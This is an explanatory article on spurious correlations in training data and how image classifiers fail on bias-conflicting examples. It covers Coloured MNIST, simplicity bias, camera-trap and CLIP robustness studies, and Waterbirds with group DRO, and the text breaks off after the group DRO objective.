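# Spurious correlations in training data and model failures on bias-conflicting examples

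## What bias-conflicting examples are and why networks fail on them

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled photographs to name what a new photograph shows. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a training set in which boats are the only objects that appear on water. If the boats also never appear out of the water, a classifier can label every training photograph correctly by detecting either the shape of a boat or water. A classifier that relies on water will then label a duck on a pond as a boat and fail to recognize a boat on a trailer.

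A spurious correlation, such as the one between water and boats, is a statistical link between the label and a feature that does not define it. The link holds in the training data but can break elsewhere. The feature is called the cue (papers also say bias attribute, spurious attribute or shortcut). An example is bias-aligned if a rule using only the cue would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule would classify it wrongly. A boat at sea is bias-aligned, while the duck on the pond and the boat on the trailer are bias-conflicting.

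Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on what the classifier is for. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) give the example of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. If the task is to sort the pictures by habitat, the classifier should use the background, and the bird's features become the spurious cue. They also separate correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, such as the one between boats and water. Others come from sampling, as when every waterbird picture in a dataset has a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. More careful collection can remove the signature, but it can do little about the link between boats and water. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that opportunities to learn spurious correlations remain even when a dataset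 grows by orders of magnitude.

The boat dataset is an extreme case because it contains no bias-conflicting examples. Some definitions fit it poorly. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define the cue as an attribute that does not predict the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that the strength of a correlation should not affect whether it counts as spurious, since even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The datasets that researchers use to study the problem usually contain a few bias-conflicting examples, and the number of these examples matters a great deal.

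To measure these failures, researchers sort examples into groups, each containing all examples that share one label and one value of the cue. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups: boats on water, boats on land, other things on water and other things on land. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over a whole test set, so it depends on how large each group is in that set. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set up their experiments on bird photographs and other data this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

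Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model that minimises the average loss on the training set, without regard to groups. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For classification it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Every example has the same weight in the average, so a group with half a percent of the examples supplies half a percent of the terms. The formula has no term for the cue, so it does not penalise a model for using it.

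An ordinary internal test does not expose the problem either, because its held-out data come from the same sources as the training data and the cue still works there. An external test uses data from a source that supplied no training examples. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the weakness of internal tests with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on these images did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fit the original images, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Adding more test images with the old layout would not have shown whether the network used shape or position, since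 both rules classify them correctly. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Their examples include cows on grass and X-rays that show a hospital's metal token.

### The Coloured MNIST experiment

Nam and colleagues wanted a dataset in which they could set the strength of the correlation, so they added colour to MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. According to the appendix to *Learning from Failure*, they drew ten colours at random and paired each with one digit. A bias-aligned image shows a digit in its paired colour, with a little random variation, and a bias-conflicting image shows it in one of the other nine. The training set has 60,000 images, and a plain network with three hidden layers of 100 units each is trained to identify the digit.

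Their formal definition of a biased dataset describes each input by a set of attributes, including the target $y$ (here the digit) and a bias attribute $a_b$ (here the colour). The dataset is biased if it meets two conditions. The first is that $H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0$, where $H$ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the bias attribute is known. The second is that some decision rule outside the set of intended rules classifies by $a_b$. Coloured MNIST meets both conditions. Before one sees the image, the uncertainty about the digit is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. When 99.5% of the images are bias-aligned, knowing the colour reduces this to about 0.06 bits. The unintended rule assigns a digit to each of the ten colours and is right 99.5% of the time.

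At that setting the trained network reached 28.15% accuracy on bias-conflicting test images. On a balanced test set, which contains every combination of digit and colour equally often, it reached 35.34%. The two figures describe the same behaviour. Ten digits and ten colours make a hundred combinations, of which ten are bias-aligned, so aligned images make up one tenth of the balanced set. The network gets practically all of those right:

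$$0.1 \times 100\% + 0.9 \times 28.15\% = 35.3\%$$

The same kind of network scored 96.41% on the balanced set after training on images without the correlation, so the digits themselves are not hard to classify.

Nam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with more conflicting images in the training set. The last column of the table is calculated, not measured. It gives the accuracy each network would reach on a test set with the same mix of aligned and conflicting images as its training set, again assuming it gets all aligned images right.

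| Bias-aligned share of training images | Bias-conflicting training images | Accuracy on bias-conflicting test images | Accuracy on the balanced set | Accuracy on a test set mixed like the training set (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 300 | 28.15% | 35.34% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 600 | 44.83% | 50.34% | 99.4% |
| 98% | 1,200 | 58.13% | 62.29% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 3,000 | 75.17% | 77.63% | 98.8% |

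Increasing the number of conflicting images tenfold raises accuracy on such images from 28% to 75%. That is a large gain from changing under 5% of the training set, but it still leaves the network about 20 points below its accuracy without the correlation. The last column shows the opposite trend. A developer who tested each network on a random sample held out from its own data would rate the worst of the four networks highest.

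Even when 99.5% of training images are aligned, the network learns something about the shapes of digits, though colour usually overrides it. It scores 28% on bias-conflicting images, where a pure colour rule would score zero and random guessing would score 10%. At 99% aligned, accuracy on these images stayed between 45% and 51% across the four levels of colour noise that Nam and colleagues tried.

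### Why the network relies on the colour

Nam and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy depends on which attribute the network has to name, so the strength of the correlation cannot be the whole explanation. They used coloured digits, with 99% of training images aligned, which makes the correlation equally strong in both directions. Networks trained to name the digit scored 50.34% on the balanced set, against 96.41% for networks trained without the correlation. When the network had to name the colour instead, so that the digit became the cue, the scores were 99.97% and 100%. They found the same asymmetry in object photographs degraded with effects such as fog, snow and blur, with each type of object paired with one effect. The correlation lowered accuracy by about one point when networks had to name the effect, and from 80.00% to 22.72% when they had to name the object.

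Nam and colleagues conclude that a cue does harm only when it is easier to learn than the target. They call such a bias malignant, and a bias that does not reduce accuracy benign. In Coloured MNIST, colour is easier to learn than digit identity because a network can detect it from any inked pixel, whereas identifying a digit depends on the relative positions of many pixels.

The loss during training supports this reading. When the digit is the target, the loss on bias-aligned images quickly drops to almost nothing. The loss on bias-conflicting images rises at first and starts to fall only once the loss on the aligned images is close to zero. We would expect this rise if the network is learning to match colours to digits, because it becomes more confident of the wrong answer on every conflicting image. When colour is the target instead, the two loss curves nearly coincide. *Identifying Spurious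 Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) reports the same order of events on its own version of Coloured MNIST with a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Up to the second pass through the data, the network's output depended almost entirely on colour.

Later in training, the conflicting images are the only ones that still produce much loss, so the network partly corrects itself, which presumably explains the 28%. But a large network can also reduce the loss on 300 conflicting images by memorising each one, which doesn't help it classify new ones. Sagawa and colleagues found networks that classified almost every training example correctly, including those in the rarest groups, but still did badly on new examples from those groups.

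Shah and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), pushed the preference for easy features to its limit. They built inputs out of two images side by side: an MNIST 0 with a photograph of a car for one class, an MNIST 1 with a photograph of a truck for the other. Either half is enough for a perfect score. The trained networks depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph with one from the other class did not change their answers. Larger networks, stronger regularisation and ensembles of several networks behaved the same way. In an artificial dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all of them fully predictive, scrambling the 249 left the AUC at 1.0, and scrambling the simple one took it to 0.5. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

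This result may depend partly on the method used to look for features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-photograph task and reports that a method based on spectral analysis finds networks that use the photograph. This means that such networks exist but ordinary training does not find them.

### A theoretical account

This preference is called simplicity bias. Gradient-based training tends to find simple functions before complex ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this bias makes a model rely on a spurious cue in a case small enough to follow by hand.

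Each input in this model is a list of $d$ numbers, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The correct label is $-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ and $-1$ when they agree. Either number alone predicts the label no better than chance. The third number, $x_3$, is the cue, which equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of bias-conflicting examples. The remaining numbers are noise. A small two-layer network trains on this data by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on a random batch of examples.

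In a very short opening phase of training, the weight that each unit puts on $x_3$ takes the same sign as the unit's contribution to the output. The two then reinforce each other, and the weight on the cue grows exponentially. Soon the network classifies the bias-aligned examples correctly by a wide margin, and its failure on the conflicting examples becomes permanent. Examples with a wide margin have almost no loss, so they barely change the weights, and the aligned examples are nearly all of the data. Learning therefore slows down while the part of the network that would combine $x_1$ and $x_2$ is still tiny. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that as $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the aligned examples and to zero on the conflicting ones. This happens even with enough data to learn the true rule had $x_3$ carried no information.

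The proof holds only if the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as $d$ increases, and it covers only one very small type of network. For a fixed share, the paper offers preliminary but more encouraging evidence. The network does seem to learn the true rule eventually, although it also keeps the cue. The experiments in *Complexity Matters* (2024) agree with both findings. Stronger correlations and simpler cues slowed the learning of the intended feature, and the cue stayed in the network even after it had fully learned that feature.

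LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem explains the order of learning. It has less to say about why 3,000 conflicting images should help so much more than 300, and here an argument from data compression is useful. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels, counting both the bits needed to write down the rule and the bits needed to correct the rule's errors. For a rule $p$ and $N$ examples the total is

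$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its inaccuracy costs. With little data the first term dominates and a short rule is best. As $N$ increases, accuracy becomes worth paying for.

The colour list in Coloured MNIST is a short rule, and the number of bits needed to encode each label once the colour is known is the conditional entropy from the definition of a biased dataset. At 99.5% aligned, that is 0.06 bits per label, or about 3,700 bits over 60,000 images. At 95% aligned, it is 0.44 bits per label, or about 26,700 in all. An ideal compressor would switch to reading digits only if a rule for doing so took up less than that total in extra space, so the limit is about seven times as large for the second dataset. This matches the direction of the results Nam and colleagues measured, but not quite their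 shape, because an ideal compressor would switch from one rule to the other at some point, while the accuracies in the table climb gradually.

On this account, more data does not always prevent a network from relying on a spurious cue. Marty and colleagues also consider a cue that is more complicated than the intended feature but more predictive, using a large bank of watermarks in the image margin as their example. With a small dataset, encoding this cue takes more extra bits than its better predictions save, so the intended feature is favored. A large enough dataset reverses this preference because the savings grow with the number of examples.

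### Training a second network on the failures of the first

Nam and colleagues use the order of learning to correct the bias without labels for the cue. They train two networks on the same images and make the first as biased as possible. Its loss function, generalised cross-entropy, multiplies the usual gradient for each image by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability that the network already gives to the correct label and $q$ is 0.7. This factor is 0.93 for an image with $p = 0.9$ but only 0.20 for one with $p = 0.1$, so the images that the network fits early dominate its training, and it learns to rely on colour. The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but each image $x$ has the weight $W(x) = \frac{CE(f_B(x),\,y)}{CE(f_B(x),\,y) + CE(f_D(x),\,y)}$, where $f_B$ is the biased network and $f_D$ the second one. If the biased network has a loss of 3 on an image and the second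 network a loss of 1, the weight is 0.75. On an aligned image, the losses might be 0.01 and 0.5, which gives a weight of about 0.02. The second network therefore learns mainly from the images that the first one gets wrong.

With 99.5% of the training images aligned, this raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 28.15% to 63.49%. With 95% aligned, accuracy rose from 75.17% to 85.77%. Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO, which requires the colour of every training image, reached 57.07% and 83.11% in the same two settings. The method depends on deliberately exaggerating the first network's bias. When Nam and colleagues trained that network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, at 99% aligned, the second network scored 44.44%, no better than standard training. In their training curves, the second network reaches about 80% on both kinds of image, so it does worse on aligned images than standard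 training, which gets essentially all of them right.

The method in *Learning from Failure* (2020) assumes that what a network learns early is what it should not have learned. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one referee objected to this assumption. For someone who wants to classify coloured digits by colour, the quickly learned feature is the right one and the digit is the nuisance. To apply the method with confidence, one must already know that colour is unwanted and that the network learns it faster, which is the kind of expert knowledge the method was meant to do without. The referee more or less withdrew the objection once the authors promised to state what knowledge their method uses, but it still holds, because the algorithm cannot detect when the easy feature is also the correct one.

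Another referee doubted that a feature can be called easy without specifying the network and how it is trained. The same cue might be harmful under one architecture, learning rate or number of training steps and harmless under another. There is good evidence for this. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the position of the stars and moons, because its design prevents it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer algorithm for training networks, on MNIST digits with one added pixel as the cue. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because it favours the dominant feature, which was then the digit. When the pixel was bright, this bias led SGD towards the cue, and Muon, which learns both features at about the same time, did better. *Complexity Matters* adds that the two phases of learning cannot always be told apart, which limits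 any correction that depends on detecting the cue early. Coloured MNIST avoids a further difficulty, because the researchers added the cue themselves and so knew what it was.

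## Animals in unfamiliar places and photographs from unfamiliar cameras

Ordinary photographs can contain spurious cues that no one added deliberately. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested ClarifAI, a commercial image-recognition service, on photographs of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For another seaside picture, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

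A few photographs cannot show why the service failed, because the cows may also have differed in size, lighting or pose. Beery and colleagues wanted a large set of pictures in which the place changed while as much as possible stayed the same, and they found one in wildlife monitoring.

### The camera-trap experiment

A camera trap is a camera that biologists leave in one spot to record passing animals. Heat or motion triggers it to take up to five frames in a row, so no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues picked 20 camera sites at random in the American Southwest, which gave them 57,868 images, some empty and the rest showing 15 kinds of animal. They kept to one region so that a new site would have a new background but roughly the same animals.

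The background becomes a cue for the species because it hardly changes between images from the same camera, and each site has its own mix of animals. Suppose that nine out of ten animals at a certain stream crossing are raccoons. A classifier that recognises the crossing can predict "raccoon" every time and be right nine times out of ten. That doesn't help at a new site. This differs slightly from Coloured MNIST, where a conflicting image has a colour that the network has learned to link to another digit. The classifier has never seen the new site's background, so a rule based on backgrounds either gives no prediction or gives the one for whichever familiar site looks most similar.

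Beery and colleagues set aside nine sites for the external test and one more for choosing between versions of the model. At the other ten sites, they used images from even days for training and images from odd days for the internal test. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have put different seasons, with different vegetation and animals, into the training and test sets. This left 13,553 images for training, 15,827 for the internal test and 23,275 for the external test.

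The classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the share of images or sequences it misclassified, excluding empty frames. The "cropped" rows come from classifiers given only the part of each image inside the box around the animal, and the "sequence" rows use the most confident prediction across all frames in a sequence.

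| What the classifier saw | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites | Difference in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Whole image, sequence | 17.70% | 34.53% | 16.8 | 95% |
| Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 140% |
| Cropped animal, sequence | 7.06% | 15.77% | 8.7 | 123% |

Error roughly doubled at new sites in every case. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so Beery and colleagues think it probably does not explain the gap. Collecting more pictures at the same ten sites would not have closed it. When they increased the training data from a quarter of the cropped images to half and then all of them, accuracy at new sites rose by less than three points in total. Varying the number of training sites between two and ten made little difference, though they expected far more than ten to help.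 A method that trains a network to ignore which site an image came from did no better than standard training.

### What cropping leaves unexplained

Cropping removes most of the background, so it gives a rough idea of how much of the gap the background causes. The gap falls by about half, from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points. But cropping also enlarges the animal, which makes it easier to recognise at any site, and error at familiar sites falls by more than half. The relative increase in error at new sites therefore rises from 115% to 140%. By either measure, a classifier that is shown little except the animal still does much worse at new sites.

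Beery and colleagues list six things that make camera-trap images hard to classify: poor light, motion blur, small or distant animals, bushes and rocks in the way, camouflage, and animals so close that only part of the body shows. These problems also occur at familiar sites, so they can contribute to the performance gap between familiar and new sites only if they are more common at new sites or if the model has learned to handle them only at familiar ones. Some mistakes at new sites had little to do with the background. In one sequence of cropped images, the classifier labelled a bobcat as a cat with an average confidence of 0.82. In another, it labelled a bobcat in an unusual pose as a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84.

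Detecting animals transferred to new sites much better than identifying their species. Beery and colleagues trained detectors to draw boxes around animals and scored them by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the animals and draws fewer wrong boxes. One detector scored 77.1% at familiar sites and 70.2% at new ones. Using the most confident detection from each sequence, it scored 84.8% and 84.1%. This fits the explanation based on species mix, because a model can use the site to predict which species will appear, but the site is probably less useful for predicting where in the frame an animal will stand.

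### Camera-trap models since 2018

The test became a series of competitions called iWildCam. Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues, in *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset*, set up the first to test whether classifiers work at new sites. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) describes the next, which moved the test to a new region with a partly different set of species. This is closer to what biologists need, but it no longer isolates the effect of the background. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute the sometimes catastrophic losses in new regions both to changed backgrounds and to species absent from the training data. Because detectors transfer better, they use a general detector to find the animals and a classifier trained on a small set of labelled local images to identify them.

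Such two-stage systems are now common. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a large comparison in which classifying the detector's crops instead of whole images improved F1, averaged over species, by around 25%. (F1 combines the share of a species' images that the model finds with the share of its identifications that are right.) New sites remain a problem. The same paper cites an evaluation of camera-trap platforms on users' own images, which reported low to moderate success at finding most species and concluded that most users would still have to check the predictions.

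Developers have become more careful about what their scores mean. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents a model for 31 classes of British wildlife with strong internal results, but warns that these do not show how it will perform at a new site, with a new camera model or in another season. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) tests its models on three public datasets not used for training. It also estimates the uncertainty of the scores by resampling whole camera sites, or whole sequences where the sites are unknown. Images from one camera share a background, so treating them as independent tests would make the scores look more certain than they are.

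### CLIP and the CounterAnimal photographs

The classifiers in the 2018 experiment learned to recognize species from fewer than 14,000 images taken at ten sites. A model trained on much of the web's photography might have seen enough cows on beaches to stop relying on grass. CLIP is a family of vision-language models that learn to match images with their captions from hundreds of millions or billions of pairs. Without further training on the possible labels, CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with "a photo of" followed by each label and picking the closest match.

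CLIP had done well on earlier tests of robustness, but Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, point out that those tests were designed around the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. They built a dataset, CounterAnimal, around the weaknesses of CLIP instead. For each animal, they downloaded between 300 and 800 recent photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They discarded photographs that were mislabelled or in which the animal was largely hidden or too small, and labelled the backgrounds by hand as snow, grass, water, sky and so on. They ran one CLIP model on every remaining photograph, using the 1,000 class names of ImageNet as possible answers, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with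 the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. CounterAnimal contains 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

The easy backgrounds mostly seem to be the usual ones for each animal. The model used to select the backgrounds recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. However, Wang and colleagues sorted the backgrounds by the model's mistakes and did not count how often each one appears in the training data, so calling the two groups "common" and "uncommon" is an interpretation.

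The table shows some of their results. B, L and bigG are model sizes in increasing order. The last column is the error on hard photographs divided by the error on easy ones, calculated from the two accuracies.

| Model and training data | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy | Drop in points | Ratio of errors (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (the selecting model) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
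| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

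The model used to select the photographs has the largest drop because its own errors defined the groups. But every other CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tried also did worse on the hard photographs, by 9 to 24 points. Larger models had smaller drops. More data by itself made little difference. ViT-B/16 had a drop of 20.9 points after training on the 400 million pairs of LAION-400M and 20.0 points after training on the two billion of LAION-2B. Careful filtering helped more. ViT-L/14 had a drop of 16.0 points after training on LAION-2B, but only 9.4 after training on the carefully filtered DataComp-1B, which has about half as many pairs.

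Wang and colleagues conclude that scale and data quality make CLIP more robust, and report that a second measure, which adjusts for a model's accuracy on the easy photographs, supports this. However, the ratio of errors stays between 1.7 and 1.9 in every row, so better models reduce mistakes on both groups by about the same proportion. That is still a large improvement for someone who only cares how often the model is wrong about vultures in trees, but it is weaker evidence that the model has stopped using the background.

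With the same ViT-B/16 architecture, the ImageNet-trained model lost 10 points and the CLIP model trained on LAION-2B lost 20. But Wang and colleagues deliberately chose backgrounds that mislead CLIP, and the ImageNet models had trained on exactly the 1,000 classes in the test. Their result shows that the two kinds of training lead to different weaknesses, and that CLIP can do well on tests built around ImageNet models without being robust in general. It does not show that ImageNet training is safer. *From What to How* (2025), which used a different set of misleading images, found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers.

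Wang and colleagues also give a reason why captions should not solve the problem. They proved that training a simplified linear version of CLIP will align a caption with the background if a background feature almost always appears with that caption and takes up enough of the image. They then fine-tuned real CLIP models on photographs with coloured backgrounds, where 80% of each class had one particular colour. Training with captions gave no real advantage over ordinary training on labels, even when the captions named the background colour.

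### How much of the CounterAnimal drop comes from the background

Unlike Waterbirds, whose bird images are artificially composed, CounterAnimal uses natural photographs, in which other things change with the background. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) observes that many animals in the hard group are camouflaged and difficult even for people to find, while those in the easy group often appear on white backgrounds. A polar bear on grass may also be in a different pose from one on snow.

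Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate the causes by finding which part of each image a CLIP model had used. Their method divides the image into regions whose parts CLIP represents similarly, blocks the model's access to one region at a time, and measures how far the match between image and label falls. They count a mistake as background-driven if the regions that matter most lie mainly outside the animal. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.23% and 7.26% of those mistakes were background-driven. Background-driven mistakes therefore occurred on about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, and account for roughly a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Most of the other mistakes confused similar animals, such as jaguar and cheetah.

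A second experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that the background does matter. It is a counterfactual test, which changes the background and tries to leave the object alone. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with little change for some classes and drops of more than 50 points for others. Damage to the objects during editing could cause such a drop, but human raters gave the edits an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the objects, according to the 2026 supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*.

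The two findings are compatible. A swan in a kitchen is a stranger picture than a polar bear on grass, so the edited images test a larger change. The region method may also miss part of the effect, because an unusual background can lower the right animal's score just enough for a similar animal to score higher. The mistake would then not count as background-driven, because the model's main evidence would still be the animal. *Concept Regions Matter* therefore gives good reason not to attribute the whole CounterAnimal drop to reliance on the background, but its estimate of a tenth probably understates the background's influence.

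*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, OCCAM, which isolates the object before classifying it. For two CLIP models trained on filtered data, the gaps of about 10 and 6 points were almost the same with and without OCCAM, so something other than the background must cause much of them.

### Traces of the camera in the image

Cropping a photograph perfectly to the animal does not remove every spurious cue, because the sensor, its settings and file compression all leave slight patterns in the animal's pixels as well as in the background. At the camera-trap sites of 2018, some cameras lit animals with infrared light and others with a white flash, so a new site could also mean a new type of camera.

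Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, showed that widely used models pick up traces of the camera that took a photograph. They tested 47 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They covered the central 95% of each photograph, so that the encoders could not recognise what it showed, and trained a simple linear classifier to name the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's output. With nine manufacturers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every CLIP-like encoder, and more than 30% with some. No photographer appeared in both the training and the test pictures, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising a photographer's style.

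An encoder may carry information about the camera without making mistakes because of it. To test for such mistakes, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one picture, the encoder had to find the other picture of the same subject among pictures of other things. When those other things were photographed with a different type of camera than the query, some encoders almost always succeeded. When they were photographed with the same type, the success rate of one such encoder fell below 85%, because it matched the query to the wrong object when the two pictures came from similar cameras.

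Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, suspected that this sensitivity comes from a correlation in the training data, since people photograph different subjects with different equipment and settings. In LAION, for example, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test their explanation, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied the share of images that received their class's setting instead of a random one. As this share rose, the networks' output contained more information about the compression, and also about the camera make and lens opening, which the researchers had not manipulated. Accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training images. As with Coloured MNIST, a developer with only an internal test would have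 chosen the worse network.

They repeated the test with real differences between cameras. They drew three sets of 6.4 million images from LAION, in which the link between topic and camera settings was weaker than usual, typical, or stronger than usual, and trained CLIP-style networks on each. The networks trained on the set with the stronger link were the least accurate at recognising objects, and the camera interfered more with their search for twins.

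They also tried two corrections on a network trained on the unaltered ImageNet images. One adds blur, colour changes and greyscale copies during training. The other adds a layer to a finished network and trains it to keep a classifier from detecting the compression settings. The camera effect in the table is the percentage-point difference in success at finding the twin between the two kinds of distracting picture.

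| Correction | Accuracy at naming the camera maker (chance 11.1%) | Camera effect | Object recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Altered training images | 21.4% | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 19.4% | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 18.9% | 1.6 | 76.5% |

Altering the training images more than halved the camera effect but lowered accuracy by about one point. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relied less on traces that become unreliable under new conditions, but training on greyscale images could help with drawings for simpler reasons.

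The search for twins arranges the distracting pictures to do as much harm as possible, so its results do not measure how often the camera makes an ordinary application fail, a question Stojnić and colleagues leave open. The danger should be greatest where the equipment is correlated with the label, as it can be when hospitals with different X-ray machines treat different patients. In the camera-trap experiment, the site determined the background, the camera and the mix of species, so the 11-point gap that remained after cropping could include an effect of the camera. Measuring that effect would require photographing the same animals in the same places with different cameras.

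## Waterbirds and CelebA: accuracy on the rarest groups

In camera-trap pictures and in CounterAnimal, many things change along with the background. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by composing their own pictures. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which includes an outline of every bird, and pasted each one onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set of the resulting dataset, Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

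Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. The sizes of the other three groups follow approximately from the 95% rule:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | about 3,500 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly. In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background, so that they had enough waterbirds on land to measure accuracy reliably. They report average test accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training set, so the background rule would again score 95%.

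Their second dataset, CelebA, consists of real photographs of celebrities' faces, labeled for 40 attributes. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the cue is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 (0.9%) show blond men. This correlation was already in the collection and wasn't created for an experiment.

### Accuracy on training images and on new ones

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, on each dataset. With standard training, average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively. These failures barely lower the average because the groups are so small. Waterbirds on land count for 1.2% of the Waterbirds average, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers it by about half a point. The 97.3% average is also less impressive than it looks, because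 predicting the type of bird from the background alone would score only 2.3 points less.

The same networks had a worst-group training accuracy of 100% on Waterbirds and 99.9% on CelebA. They had therefore fit the rare groups in the training data, but what they learned from those 56 waterbirds did not carry over to new ones. A developer who tracked each group's training accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

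### Group DRO

Standard training gives the 56 waterbirds on land very little weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead prepares for the possibility that the same groups will later appear in any proportions. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$ of a network with weights $\theta$, and suppose that the group makes up a share $q_g$ of future data. The expected loss is then

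$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

This is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't be larger than the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the data come from that group. The worst case over all possible proportions is therefore the loss of the worst group. Group DRO looks for the network that makes this as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

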